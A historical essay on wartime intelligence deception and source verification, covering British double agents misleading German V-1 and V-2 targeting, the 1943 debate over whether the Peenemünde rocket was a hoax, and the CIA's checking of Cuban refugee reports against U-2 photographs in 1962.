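Masterman explains that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was useless for an agent to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. The Home Defence Executive, which directed this deception, instead chose to have the agents exaggerate the number of bombs falling north and west of the centre and, where possible, keep quiet about those in the south and east. A German officer who averaged their reports would conclude that the bombs were flying too far, and would shorten the range of bombs already falling short.

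*The Mare's Nest* (Irving, 1964), a history of the German secret weapons, describes a more elaborate scheme and credits it to R. V. Jones. The agents were to report real explosions beyond central London, but give them the times of bombs that had fallen short. Suppose one bomb lands in Streatham, in the south, at 9:00 and another in Hampstead, in the north, at 9:20. The agent reports an explosion in Hampstead at 9:00. The Germans know when they launched each bomb, so they match his report to the first one, conclude that it flew as far as Hampstead, and reduce the range setting. Aerial photographs of Hampstead would show real damage but not when it happened.

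Masterman's account differs on the times. He says that the places mattered for the V-1, because the British doubted that the Germans could link a reported time to a particular bomb. He describes false timing only for the V-2 rockets, which began to arrive in September. The Germans could calculate a rocket's arrival time accurately, so the agents reported real incidents in central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. Masterman wrote in 1945 with access to the files, while Irving thanks Jones for many of his details. Jones may have proposed the timing trick in June without the agents using it much until the autumn. Either version of the deception would have led the Germans to shorten the range.

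Irving gives an example of how the agents' reports changed. One early message, from an agent the Germans considered very reliable, listed damage all over London and as far south as Guildford and Southampton. Later in June, a set of reports covered seven incidents, none of them south of the Thames, although more than three-quarters of the bombs had fallen there.

The Germans also had a source the British did not control. OSTRO, the Lisbon businessman who made his reports up, was sending Berlin his own accounts of where the bombs fell, and Berlin believed them. The British plotted his claims on a map and chose their agents' reports to compensate. For example, if ten OSTRO reports averaged exactly on target and the British wanted all thirty reports to average two miles too far, their agents' twenty had to average three miles too far. Because the British knew what OSTRO had reported, his reports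 did little to protect the Germans.

### The radio transmitters

Some V-1s carried small radio transmitters. Receivers at two or more places could each measure the direction of the signal, and the bomb was where the lines crossed. Its last position before the signal stopped showed roughly where it came down. On 10 July 1944 the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, passed on a Berlin informant's message that about 10% of V-1s would carry short-wave sets (*Memorandum for the President*, 1944). The informant thought the sets would steer the bombs, but in Irving's account the Germans used them to plot where the bombs went.

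According to Irving, Wachtel's plots of these bombs put their average point of impact "to the left and short" of the aiming point. London lies north-west of the Somme, where many of the ramps stood, so left and short means roughly south of the aiming point. The plots therefore agreed with what the British knew from counting craters. Irving concludes that Wachtel cannot have believed the plots, because he then shortened his range even further.

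Wachtel's actions are fairly good evidence that he trusted the agents over the radio bearings. Suppose the agents' reports put the average impact point three miles too far and the bearings put it three miles short. An officer who trusted both equally would leave the range alone. One who shortened it must have given the agents more than half the weight, unless he had some other reason. Wachtel may sometimes have had one, since the regiment aimed first at Tower Bridge and then at seven other points, mostly railway stations.

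Wachtel's staff could also have had honest doubts about the equipment. For a receiver a hundred miles from London, an error of one degree moves the bearing line by about 1.7 miles, which is not much less than the error they were trying to detect. Averaging over many bombs removes random errors but not the error from a misaligned receiver.

### How good the evidence is

Irving does not report the reasoning that retellings often attribute to the Germans, that the agents had proved reliable and so the direction-finding must be at fault. His account of the bearings appears to be the earliest in print, and he had good access, since he thanks both Wachtel and Jones for their help. But he gives no source for the words about the bombs falling to the left and short, and the British government did not allow him to identify the official documents he used. He also revised the book after 1964, so the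 passage may not have been in the first edition. His writing on Nazi Germany later discredited him as a historian.

Masterman does not mention the transmitters or Wachtel. He says only that the British were cautious because they feared the Germans might have their own way of locating the impacts.

So the transmitters probably existed, and the bombs certainly fell short. The claim that Wachtel shortened his range despite the evidence of the bearings rests on Irving, and the reasoning attributed to Wachtel's staff has even less support. The evidence that the Germans trusted the agents' reports of impacts is better. A captured German map, which Masterman cites when discussing the rockets, plots a fortnight of impacts from those reports and puts the average near Charing Cross, where the British wanted the Germans to think it was.

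### The ministers' dispute

The Chiefs of Staff approved the deception. According to Masterman, they thought that bombs that got past the defences had to fall somewhere, and that it was best to divert them from the most crowded districts. Several civilian departments objected, and the Cabinet refused to "assume any direct degree of responsibility" for changing where the bombs fell. By Irving's account, ministers agreed in late July to let the agents confuse the Germans but not push their aim in any particular direction.

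Duncan Sandys, who chaired the committee on countermeasures, appealed to Churchill in August. He thought that if the Germans were merely confused, they would try harder to find out where the bombs were landing and then correct their aim. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, asked, "Who are we to act as God?" and said the government had no right to decide that one man should die because he lived in the south and another survive because he lived in the capital.

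Morrison had already rejected a similar proposal from Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. In July German bombers had launched V-1s at Southampton, doing very little damage. Cherwell wanted the government to commiserate publicly with a "South Coast town" on its heavy losses, so that the Germans would aim more bombs at the ports. He thought this might save hundreds of Londoners a week at the cost of a few lives on the coast. Morrison called it politically dangerous. He also pointed out that people would soon know the statement was false and would then doubt other government statements.

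Accounts of the outcome conflict. Irving says that Morrison won and that the intelligence officers quietly ignored the ruling. Masterman says that the Chiefs of Staff tried again and in mid-August obtained a grudging directive. It told the controllers to "continue" sending information that would confirm the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range, and within limits to strengthen that belief. Masterman quotes the directive, so his account is more reliable on this point. The word "continue" supports Irving's claim that the agents had started before ministers agreed. In *The Double-Cross*, a short popular account on a website about the V-weapons, Morrison clashes with Churchill in person and loses, but Irving places Churchill abroad during the August meeting.

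### How many lives it saved

By the end of July, about half the bombs that came within thirty miles of London were landing within eight miles of Dulwich, a southern suburb about four miles from Trafalgar Square. For Sandys's appeal, Cherwell's office estimated that monthly casualties would rise by thousands if the Germans discovered their error and moved the average point of impact to Charing Cross, because more people lived and worked near the centre. The estimate is a forecast that compares two places where the bombs might fall, and it does not measure how much of the distance between them the agents caused.

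After the war, a scientific expert who knew nothing of the deception calculated how many more people would have died if the average impact had been five miles further west each week. Masterman relies on this calculation to claim a share in saving "many thousands of lives". It may fit the rockets better than the V-1s. Between 20 January and 17 February 1945 the rockets' average impact moved east by about two miles a week, while the V-1s were falling mainly too far south.

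The V-1s were also falling short before any agent could have influenced their range. The agents preserved that error and perhaps added a mile or two to it, although some of the southward shift may have come from the balloons and guns that brought bombs down on the way to London. The agents probably saved many lives, but the number cannot be estimated from these figures.

### Judging the instrument by the agents' record

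The agents had a good record. On 17 June, while Wachtel's crews were firing their first large salvoes, GARBO's controllers in Madrid applied for an Iron Cross for him, and Berlin agreed a week later. But a British committee had chosen the true reports that earned him this trust. A good record is evidence of honesty only if a controlled agent would probably have a worse one, and the British took care that theirs did not. Rejecting the bearings because the agents had usually been right therefore meant relying on a record the British had created.

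Even an officer who trusted the agents should have taken the disagreement between their reports and the radio bearings seriously. Suppose he thought there was a 5% chance that the British controlled the agents and an independent 10% chance that the direction-finding was badly wrong. Ignoring the small chance that both were true, the disagreement makes the odds of controlled agents against faulty equipment 0.05 × 0.90 to 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.045 to 0.095. His estimate of the chance that the agents were controlled should therefore rise from 5% to about 32%. He could still think faulty equipment was more likely, but he should not have kept adjusting the range by the agents' reports without checking them.

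Checking an agent is harder when the deceiver can foresee how the target will do it. Early in 1945 the British used TATE to convince the German navy that there were minefields off the British Isles that did not exist. They let him report real U-boat losses before the Germans knew of them, although mines had not sunk the boats. News of captured survivors then reached the Germans through the Red Cross. It confirmed only the sinkings, but the Germans came to trust TATE more about mines as well, much as GARBO's true list of divisions in Normandy had helped his story about Kent. When a real mine then crippled a U-boat whose crew gave no exact position, the Germans took this as proof of TATE's stories and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines.

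Wachtel's staff needed a check that did not depend on the agents. They could have fired V-1s with transmitters over the Baltic test range, where German observers could see them fall, and compared the bearings with the observed impact points. They could also have used the death notices in London's newspapers. In July one of Cherwell's statisticians plotted about 150 notices that named the district where the person had died by enemy action. The average impact point was Streatham Hill for the notices in *The Times* and Clapham Junction for those in the *Daily Telegraph*. Both are south of the river, as the bearings would have led the Germans to expect. Cherwell thought the results "dangerously near the truth" and suggested planting about twenty false notices among the real ones.

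## Peenemünde, 1943: testing whether the German rocket was a hoax

In 1943 Lord Cherwell argued that Germany's long-range rocket was probably a hoax. The Germans were developing the rocket, later known as the V-2, at Peenemünde, an experimental station on the Baltic coast. By that summer British intelligence had evidence of it from agents, prisoners of war and aerial photographs. R. V. Jones asked whether the Germans had planted this evidence, and he found a way to check.

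The rocket was real, so the British risked dismissing true evidence as a plant, as happened to most of the genuine plans in Whaley's sample. The Germans made the opposite mistake over Fortitude.

### The Oslo report

Soon after the war began in 1939, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering information about German weapons. If the British wanted it, the BBC was to open a German news broadcast with "Hullo, hier ist London". The BBC did so, and early in November a parcel reached the embassy containing a typed document in German and a small electronic tube for an experimental fuse, which would explode a shell as it passed near an aircraft.

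The writer described two kinds of radar, torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship, glider bombs being tested at Peenemünde, and large rocket shells that the army was developing. In a 1947 lecture, which the CIA reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones recalled that many people had argued the document must be a plant, because no one man could have known about so many projects.

The doubters had some other grounds. Sterrenburg, in *The Oslo Report 1939*, which reproduces the German text, rates the technical information very highly but calls the general military items useless or even ridiculous. One was a claim that Germany was building probably 5,000 Ju 88 bombers a month. Sterrenburg still thinks the contents ruled out a German deception, even given what the British knew in 1939. For example, the report's writer had explained how to jam German radar, which would have been a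 valuable secret to give away to win trust.

He was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who directed the central laboratory of the electrical firm Siemens & Halske. In 1938 the army's rocket engineers had asked Siemens for help with steering. Mayer probably knew about so many projects because of his job, but the British did not know who he was.

Jones decided to trust the document, and evidence gradually confirmed what it said. It described a way of measuring a bomber's distance from its base by radio, which helped him work out a German bombing aid months before the Germans relied on it. In 1942 British raiders landed at Bruneval, on the French coast, and dismantled a radar set of one of the two kinds it described. Unlike the safe truths in GARBO's reports, these were secrets the Germans badly wanted to keep, so they were much better evidence that the source was honest.

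Mayer gave little information about the rocket, however. He placed only the glider bombs at Peenemünde, and he wrote that the rocket shells were at an early stage and would not fly straight. The British heard almost nothing more about the rockets for the next three years.

### Agents, prisoners and photographs

Late in 1942 an agent whose reliability was still unknown sent the first of three reports about recent rocket trials near Swinemünde, a port close to Peenemünde. The timing fits what historians later learned from the German side, as *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, another chapter of the British official history, dates the rocket's first fully successful flight to 3 October 1942. Early in 1943 other informants linked the trials to Peenemünde itself, and the British placed agents among the foreign workers there.

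Some of the prisoners' evidence came from eavesdropping. Edwin Walker, who reviewed Irving's book for a CIA journal, highlights a conversation in March 1943 in which one captured German general mentioned the rocket to another in a bugged room. The speaker was not trying to persuade the British of anything, as a prisoner under interrogation might, although he could have been repeating a rumour. Other prisoners were less convincing. One thought the rocket might weigh sixty tons, but some of his ideas were plainly far-fetched. Another claimed to have watched the launch of a smaller rocket some years before and believed it burned alcohol.

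RAF photographs of Peenemünde from the spring of 1942 showed heavy construction work. In April 1943 the British reviewed those pictures and three newer sets in light of the other reports, and found nothing they considered decisive evidence of rockets. New photographs in June showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet across, which were indeed rockets.

Different organisations handled these streams. In a 1986 lecture (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 1987), Jones explained that reports from secret agents came through MI6, the foreign intelligence service, while photographic reconnaissance and the interrogation of prisoners each needed specialist staff. But the streams were not entirely separate, because by the spring Jones and his colleagues wanted agents briefed to fill gaps, prisoners pressed for what they knew, and a photographic watch kept on Peenemünde. A British question about rockets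 could therefore have prompted answers about rockets in more than one stream.

That is a reason to discount some of what the prisoners said. It is less of a problem for the photographs, because a briefing could not have put a 38-foot object on the ground at Peenemünde. The people who reviewed the photographs in April knew what the agents had reported and still did not claim to see a rocket, so when they identified one in June they were probably not just repeating the agents.

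### Jones's report of 26 June 1943

Jones set out his conclusions in the *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, now in The National Archives. His evidence came mainly from agents, prisoners and photography, though he also considered other types of source. He wrote that it showed, "beyond doubt of 'planting'", that the Germans had for some time been developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde. He was unsure how much of the work they did there, but the large majority of the reports were consistent with Peenemünde being the only site.

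Jones estimated that the rocket was about 38 feet long and 6 to 7 feet in diameter, and weighed 40 to 80 tons. He thought the main trouble had been controlling it in flight, and that the engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least the following year to use it. Hitler was said to want it in use within a few months. If he got his way, the rocket would probably be so erratic that London would be the only worthwhile target, and the rate of fire would be low because the Germans had made few rockets. The only immediate countermeasure Jones could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

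Mayer had described the same steering trouble in 1939, and it had affected the first trials of the finished rocket in 1942. A deceiver trying to frighten the British would have had little reason to reveal that the weapon did not work properly, although a careful one might have added the flaw for realism.

A hoax would have required the Germans to put dummy rockets where British aircraft would photograph them, let foreign workers pick up a matching story, and spread that story among officers before anyone could know which of them would be captured. The coordination this required made a hoax unlikely but not impossible, and Cherwell thought the evidence was an elaborate hoax.

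### What a hoax would have cost the Germans

The argument came to a head on 29 June, when ministers and service chiefs met as the Defence Committee. Duncan Sandys, a junior minister who had been investigating the rocket since April, wanted a heavy raid on Peenemünde as soon as the nights were long enough.

Cherwell doubted that the rocket was real. He found it hard to believe that the Germans would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon, which also seemed to be beyond what experts thought possible. He suspected the story was a cover plan for some genuine project, possibly a flying bomb. He also thought it significant that the objects in the photographs were lying in the open without camouflage. Walker blames Cherwell's attitude on personal jealousy of Sandys, but the arguments were reasonable whatever his motive, since an army that leaves its most secret weapon in full view of enemy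 aircraft is either careless or trying to deceive.

Sandys replied that Peenemünde was undoubtedly a very valuable station, and that it would be absurd to stage a hoax that would most likely bring a heavy air raid on it. Churchill then asked for Jones's opinion. Jones agreed with Sandys and confirmed that Peenemünde was one of the two most important experimental stations in Germany. He added that the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his case for the German radio beams had been in 1940. An authority on radio waves had insisted then that beams from Germany could not bend far enough round the earth to guide bombers over England, but an RAF aircraft later found them.

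The argument about the raid depends on Peenemünde being a real station. The Germans might have been willing to let the British waste bombs on a sham one, since they would have lost very little. Jones had evidence from an unrelated source that the station was real. A clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent experimental stations a circular on how to apply for petrol coupons. The addresses seemed to be in order of importance, and Peenemünde was above some stations that the British already knew were important.

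This was good evidence because the clerk was explaining petrol coupons and could hardly have known that the British would read his address list. A deceiver who wanted to make Peenemünde look important would have had to think of planting the claim in a petrol circular's address list, and then make sure that the circular reached London. In his lecture, Jones said that the petrol instructions "finished the case".

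The circular did not rule out one version of the hoax, in which the Germans displayed fake rockets at a real station. Sandys's argument addresses this version, since the fake rockets would have invited bombers to wreck genuine work. The argument is not conclusive, because it assumes that whoever planned the hoax cared about the rest of the station and expected the British to bomb it. The army and the air force had separate establishments at Peenemünde, and one might in principle not have cared about the other's. But only a very careless planner would have overlooked the chance of a raid.

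Cherwell was right to suspect a flying bomb, but the Germans were developing the rocket as well. They were testing the flying bomb at Peenemünde, so fake rockets there would have drawn British bombers to the weapon he thought they were meant to hide. Nobody at the meeting could have been certain of this weakness in his theory. Churchill's war memoirs describe a later photograph from near Peenemünde that showed a tiny aircraft beside a sloping ramp.

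The committee approved the raid. It also brought Jones into the inquiry into jet-propelled aircraft, including pilotless ones, because the rocket, genuine or not, might be distracting attention from other projects.

### The rocket's weight

The agreement between the channels established that a rocket existed, but not what it weighed or how much explosive it carried. The photographs showed the rocket's approximate size but not what was inside. Informants' estimates of the warhead's weight ranged from ten tons down to a quarter of a ton or less.

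British rocket specialists filled the gap by calculation. Jones regarded an expert as one more source, a man who "spies on the laws of nature" and can be wrong like any other spy. Most of the experts assumed that the fuel was cordite, the solid propellant familiar in Britain. A cylinder 38 feet long and 7 feet across would hold about 41 tons of water, and cordite is about one and a half times as dense as water, so a rocket made mostly of cordite would weigh 60 tons or more. Sandys's report of 28 June gave a weight of 60 to 100 tons, with 2 to 8 tons of explosive. The prisoner's guess of sixty tons seemed to fit, but the calculation it matched assumed the wrong fuel.

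The real rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. It weighed nearly 13 tons when ready to fire, including about nine tons of fuel and oxygen and a warhead of just under a ton. The prisoner who talked about alcohol had been right, but at the time nobody had a good reason to prefer his story to the others. A War Office paper in April had come closer on weight, with an estimate of nine and a half tons and a warhead of one and a quarter tons, but it put the missile's length at 95 feet and apparently also assumed solid fuel.

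These errors affected civil defence planning. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that ten-ton warheads landing on London once an hour for a month might, in theory, kill 108,000 people, and by the autumn there were plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer places. The rockets eventually killed 2,754 people in Britain, according to Alexander's article on the country's air defences, *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The forecast also assumed a rate of fire, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the error in weight alone.

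The exaggerated weight also made the hoax theory more plausible. Cherwell rightly doubted that the Germans would build a sixty-ton rocket. In October he was still arguing against a rocket of about that size, and he predicted that it would turn out to be "a mare's nest". He would have had much less to object to if the British had known that the rocket weighed 13 tons, and that the Germans could move it by road and launch it from a simple platform.

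Better information about fuel did not immediately correct British estimates of the rocket. In the late summer of 1943 a British fuel expert named Lubbock visited the United States and learned about liquid fuels and the pumps that forced them into a rocket's combustion chamber. Ten of the eleven members of a British committee then agreed that a rocket of the right size could carry one to five tons for 200 miles, or up to fifteen tons for 130 miles. The real warhead weighed about one ton, the bottom of the first range. In November another group of scientists still thought a rocket of 60 to 70 tons with a ten-ton warhead was possible. Many of them also thought it needed some kind of mortar to launch it, and the British wasted a good deal of effort looking for mortars.

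In the 1947 lecture, Jones took some pleasure in contrasting the experts' 80 tons with the 12 tons and one-ton warhead that his own section had predicted before the first rockets fell. He didn't mention that his report of June 1943 had given 40 to 80 tons. That summer he was as sure as anyone could reasonably be that the rocket was real, but the weight he passed on was at least three times too high. A minister reading the report quickly could easily have trusted both statements equally.

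### The raid and what followed

Bomber Command attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17–18 August 1943. According to the official history, it sent 597 aircraft, of which 40 did not return, while Alexander gives a figure of 471 heavy bombers. The raid killed 735 people, including some senior technicians, and damaged many buildings. According to Jones, it also burned the production drawings for the rocket just as they were ready to go to industry.

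The Germans reacted as one would expect if the work was genuine. They abandoned a plan to assemble rockets at Peenemünde and two other factories, and moved final assembly to an underground works in the Harz mountains. Hitler ordered most test launches moved further east, out of reach of bombers, and the army began firing rockets at Blizna in occupied Poland. Politics also influenced the choice of Blizna, because the SS owned the camp there and wanted control of the rocket programme.

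Within months of the June meeting, the Germans attacked British ships with a remote-controlled glider bomb that matched the one Mayer had described in 1939. According to the official history, its appearance also strengthened the case for the rocket. The argument ended in September 1944, when rockets began to fall on England.

How much time the raid gained is less certain. Jones thought that it must have delayed the Germans by several months, and that without it the rocket might have arrived before the flying bomb. The official history also credits the raid with some of the delay, but the production plan was already in difficulty, and a raid on Hamburg had happened to destroy a factory making special vehicles for the launching troops. The rockets also kept breaking up in flight. By mid-March 1944 the crews at Blizna had made 57 launch attempts. Only 26 rockets left the ground, and four of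 those reached the target area.

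## Cuba, 1962: refugee reports and U-2 photographs

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. The CIA found them by using refugee reports to decide where to take photographs. Refugees had described long objects under canvas on Cuban roads, and on 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed the area one refugee had seen a convoy heading towards. The British had compared agents' reports with photographs of Peenemünde, but the CIA made such comparisons a rule. From mid-August its analysts could not publish a report of missile bases in Cuba until photographic interpreters had checked it.

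### Hiding the missiles from each channel

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided on the deployment in the spring and planned to keep it secret until he visited Cuba in November. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reconstructs the concealment from Soviet, Cuban and American accounts, and relies heavily on Anatoli Gribkov, a general who helped plan it.

Soviet planners sent nothing about the operation by radio, even in code, to prevent interception. Officers carried every message by hand, and Soviet units in Cuba kept radio silence except for brief tests. The planners also tried to mislead spies and gossips at home. They named the operation ANADYR, after a river in the Soviet far north, issued skis and fleece-lined parkas, and told missile engineers that they were going to an Arctic island. One general already in Cuba had to ask Gribkov why his men had winter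 clothing.

American aircraft photographed Soviet ships at sea, so the crews put the missiles in the holds, covered crated weapons with metal sheets to shield them from infrared cameras, and parked trucks and tractors in plain view on deck. The soldiers stayed below deck, where temperatures reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit. Captains understated their tonnage and often gave Guinea as their destination.

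On land, the planners worried that people might report what they saw. At Mariel, one of three ports chosen for the missiles, the Soviets built a wall around the unloading area, and residents within a mile of the waterfront had to leave. Convoys moved at night, with escorts in Cuban uniforms who gave orders only in Spanish. Soviet officials also assured the Americans that the weapons were defensive. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington, delivered one such message from Khrushchev on 17 October, three days after the U-2 photographed the missiles.

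Some of these measures failed. American interceptors noticed the false port declarations, and by late August they had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in just over a month. They could tell that the operation was large but not what the ships were carrying.

The planners did far less to hide the missiles from overhead imagery. One Soviet official claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could believe this. The sites had no fences or walls, and the troops did not cover the missiles with nets until after President Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October.

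The Soviets may have expected anti-aircraft missiles to keep the U-2 away. They installed the SA-2, the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review for the agency's director a month after the nuclear missiles were discovered, found that in each region the Soviets installed the SA-2s first, then cleared out local people, and only then brought in the nuclear missiles. That order would fit a plan to prevent U-2 photography, though an army might also protect any valuable base this way.

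Hansen describes another deception, in which Cuban intelligence leaked accurate details of the deployment through émigré groups that the CIA distrusted. It also held back about 17,000 private letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them reach Miami in late September. This account comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen warns that no other officer has published one. The CIA may well have ignored the letters, but it did not ignore refugees in general. If the Cubans did leak true details, they took a considerable risk, because the CIA could use reports from a source it distrusted to decide where to take photographs.

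### Checking the refugees against photographs

The CIA had good reason to distrust reports of missiles in Cuba. Lehman counted 211 such reports in its files from before 1962, all either false or misreadings of something else. Several hundred reports of Soviet weapons, some describing intercontinental missiles, dated from before August 1960, when the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any weapons.

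For most of two years, the agency had therefore sent reports that a photograph could confirm or refute to the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which examined the U-2's film. Between 31 May and 5 October 1962, NPIC published evaluations of 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that its staff could not link to the anti-aircraft and coastal defence missiles that the Soviets were actually installing, and the photographs contradicted all three.

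In a separate count, Lehman found that between mid-August and mid-October the CIA's daily intelligence office had asked NPIC in writing to check 25 reports that might point to offensive weapons, meaning ones that could strike the United States. The office asked about many more by telephone. NPIC confirmed none of them, either because it found nothing or because it had no suitable photographs.

Before 14 October the checks had not confirmed any report of offensive missiles, but they did show that refugees had often seen real missile activity without being able to tell what kind. On 27 August, for example, the staff who chose U-2 targets used refugee reports to mark four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites, and two days later a flight found an anti-aircraft site near there. Lehman says the defensive missiles acted as a smoke-screen, because analysts who knew about them had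 an innocent explanation for almost any later sighting.

How the check became a rule is less clear. CIA's *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), a survey by the agency's inspector general, traces it to August. Kennedy wanted every effort made to check the reports, and John McCone, the CIA's director, told his staff to use every available source, NPIC in particular. The instruction was passed down by word of mouth, and the chief analyst on Cuba understood it as a ban on publishing anything that NPIC could not verify.

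McCone objected when he read this. He wrote that he had ordered a check, and that the talk of a ban sounded like an excuse. The inspector general thought the instruction had become distorted as it was passed down, and that staff had tried too hard to obey the director.

### Why the September estimate judged missiles unlikely

On 19 September the heads of the intelligence agencies approved, without dissent, a national estimate of the Soviet build-up. The estimators thought the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought an offensive missile base might provoke the invasion the Soviets were trying to deter. The Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory, even in its Eastern European satellites, and in Latin America it seemed to be relying on political influence rather than conquest. The estimators saw some military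 advantage in putting missiles in Cuba and recommended examining the possibility carefully, but concluded that a deployment "would be incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it".

They also had no good evidence of missiles. According to the inspector general, the CIA distributed the first valid report suggesting them on 20 September, one day too late.

Lehman criticises the estimate on other grounds. He thinks the estimators should have given more weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet troops were manning the new sites. They were still comparing Cuba with slow Soviet arms programmes in Egypt and Iraq. But in August, during a dispute between Indonesia and the Netherlands, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The patrols were much less risky than the build-up in Cuba, but they were already a departure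 from the Soviets' usual caution.

McCone disagreed with the estimate. He had been raising the possibility of offensive missiles since 10 August, and he repeated it in cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He could not see why the Soviets would build such expensive air defences unless they had something to hide. The inspector general looked for secret information that only McCone had seen and found none.

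McCone was right, but the anti-aircraft missiles were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight. Holland (2005) points out in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* that the Soviets had already sent the same type to other client states. On 13 October, the day before the U-2 flew, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, reviewed a selection of recent reports and saw no reason to change his mind.

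Lehman found no evidence that the estimate influenced later decisions. The inspector general thought it had, and gave an example. A source in Cuba described rockets more than 20 metres long coming ashore at Mariel on the night of 19 September. When CIA headquarters distributed the report on 2 October, it added a comment that the source had more likely seen SA-2s, which are only about 10 metres long. Headquarters had no other evidence about the unloading. It based the comment on the estimate and on photographs from 29 August, three weeks before the sighting. Anyone who then used the report to test the estimate would have been reading a comment based partly on that estimate.

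### Why the U-2 stayed away from western Cuba

Kennedy had approved two U-2 flights a month over Cuba. The flight on 29 August found SA-2 sites in the west, and the one on 5 September found more in the centre. In the same fortnight, a U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin and another was lost over China. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, called a meeting in his office to review the flights.

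The CIA wanted long flights over the rest of the island. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared an international uproar if Cuba shot down a plane, and did not want flights over Cuban territory combined with flights over international waters. Officials at the meeting settled on four shorter missions, two offshore and two that would quickly cross small parts of the island. Lehman found no written order to avoid the SA-2s, but the planners had to give an assurance that the routes avoided them. None of the four missions covered the west, where the Soviets were about to deliver the first nuclear missiles.

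Cloud then delayed the missions. The CIA launched only when forecasters expected less than 25% cloud cover, and between 12 September and 7 October the weather was too bad on 20 of the 26 days. The threat of anti-aircraft missiles had already kept the U-2 out of western Cuba, though none had been fired and McCone argued on 4 October that they were almost certainly not yet operational.

Holland blames the gap mainly on political caution in the White House and State Department. Lehman judges the officials less harshly, saying they had seen nothing alarming in the August and September photographs and so felt no urgent need to photograph the same places again. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Holland nor Lehman found evidence that participants in the 10 September meeting discussed offensive missiles.

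### Two convoys and a target card

On the night of 12 September a refugee saw 20 Soviet trucks in Havana, towing trailers 65 to 70 feet long that carried objects under canvas. When questioned after leaving Cuba, the refugee said the objects resembled the SS-4, a medium-range nuclear missile. The CIA distributed the report on 21 September. A second refugee had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 September. That report reached Washington ten days later.

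The analysts tentatively concluded that both people had seen the same convoy and that it might have carried SS-4s. The sightings were five days apart, so there could have been two convoys. The reports were also not entirely independent, because both had come through the CIA's interrogation centre at Opa Locka, near Miami, where a leading question could have influenced each of them. But the analysts did not need to settle this, because they had a location that a U-2 could photograph.

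Between 1 and 3 October the analysts prepared a target card, a request for photographs, asking for a search of the area around San Cristóbal with particular attention to SS-4s. Few if any CIA analysts on Cuba had clearance for the U-2 programme, so they did not know that the September flights had avoided the west, and they could not know how long they would have to wait for photographs. Lehman thinks they may have put off publishing from day to day, hoping that photographs would soon arrive.

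Arthur Lundahl, the head of NPIC, had his staff draw a map of the parts of Cuba the U-2 had not photographed since early September. According to Holland, McCone nearly jumped out of his chair when he saw it. On 4 October McCone complained to the Special Group, the senior committee that oversaw the flights, that nobody had photographed western Cuba for over a month. On 9 October the committee gave San Cristóbal first priority. McCone had demanded sweeping coverage, but according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), a review in a CIA journal, he got a single curtailed flight over the west.

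Weather delayed the flight again, until 14 October. The pilot, Major Richard Heyser, took 928 photographs in about six minutes, and the film reached NPIC the next morning. Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba* page reproduces part of the CIA's 16 October memorandum to the White House. The memorandum describes two areas in the mountains west-southwest of Havana that appeared to contain medium-range missiles in the early stages of deployment. At the first, the interpreters counted 14 large tents, 15 smaller ones and 75 vehicles. Kennedy learned of the discovery on 16 October.

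The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say* (1992) calls the flight lucky. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an account by NPIC's successor, NGA, denies that the missiles were found by luck. The target card supports NGA, since the refugees' reports had sent the plane to San Cristóbal. But Heyser flew at an angle to the planned route, and the two tracks happened to cross there.

### What the rule filtered out

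Without checking its reports, the CIA would have passed on many false alarms. Any of the 211 earlier reports could have looked like a reason to attack Cuba. Politicians made similar claims. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* recounts that Senator Kenneth Keating announced on 10 October that there were six missile bases in Cuba, but would not give McCone any details. McCone could do little with the claim without a source or location.

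The check was also useful after the crisis, when people in Cuba reported that the Soviets had hidden some of the missiles instead of removing them. The CIA document collection *The Aftermath* includes a memorandum of 29 November on these reports. Photographs and other checks had not clearly confirmed any of them, but analysts could not disprove them all. They therefore estimated separately how many missiles the Soviets had delivered. Only seven of the ships involved had hatches large enough for the missiles, and these had made 13 voyages. Six voyages had almost certainly carried strategic missiles, probably at least six each, or at least 36 in all. The Soviets said they had delivered 42 and removed them all. The analysts found this consistent with their evidence, though they could not exclude a few more.

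The following February McCone (1963), in *McCone Statement*, reported that his staff had meticulously checked the rumours of remaining missiles "with completely negative findings".

The photographs left some questions open. An American assessment that October, which the Office of the Historian has published, noted several refugee reports of FROGs, short-range tactical missiles, but no photographs of them. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, the CIA could never tell Kennedy for certain where the nuclear warheads were. A strict rule requiring photographic confirmation would have left the FROG reports unpublished, although FROGs could have destroyed an American invasion force.

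### What waiting for photographs cost

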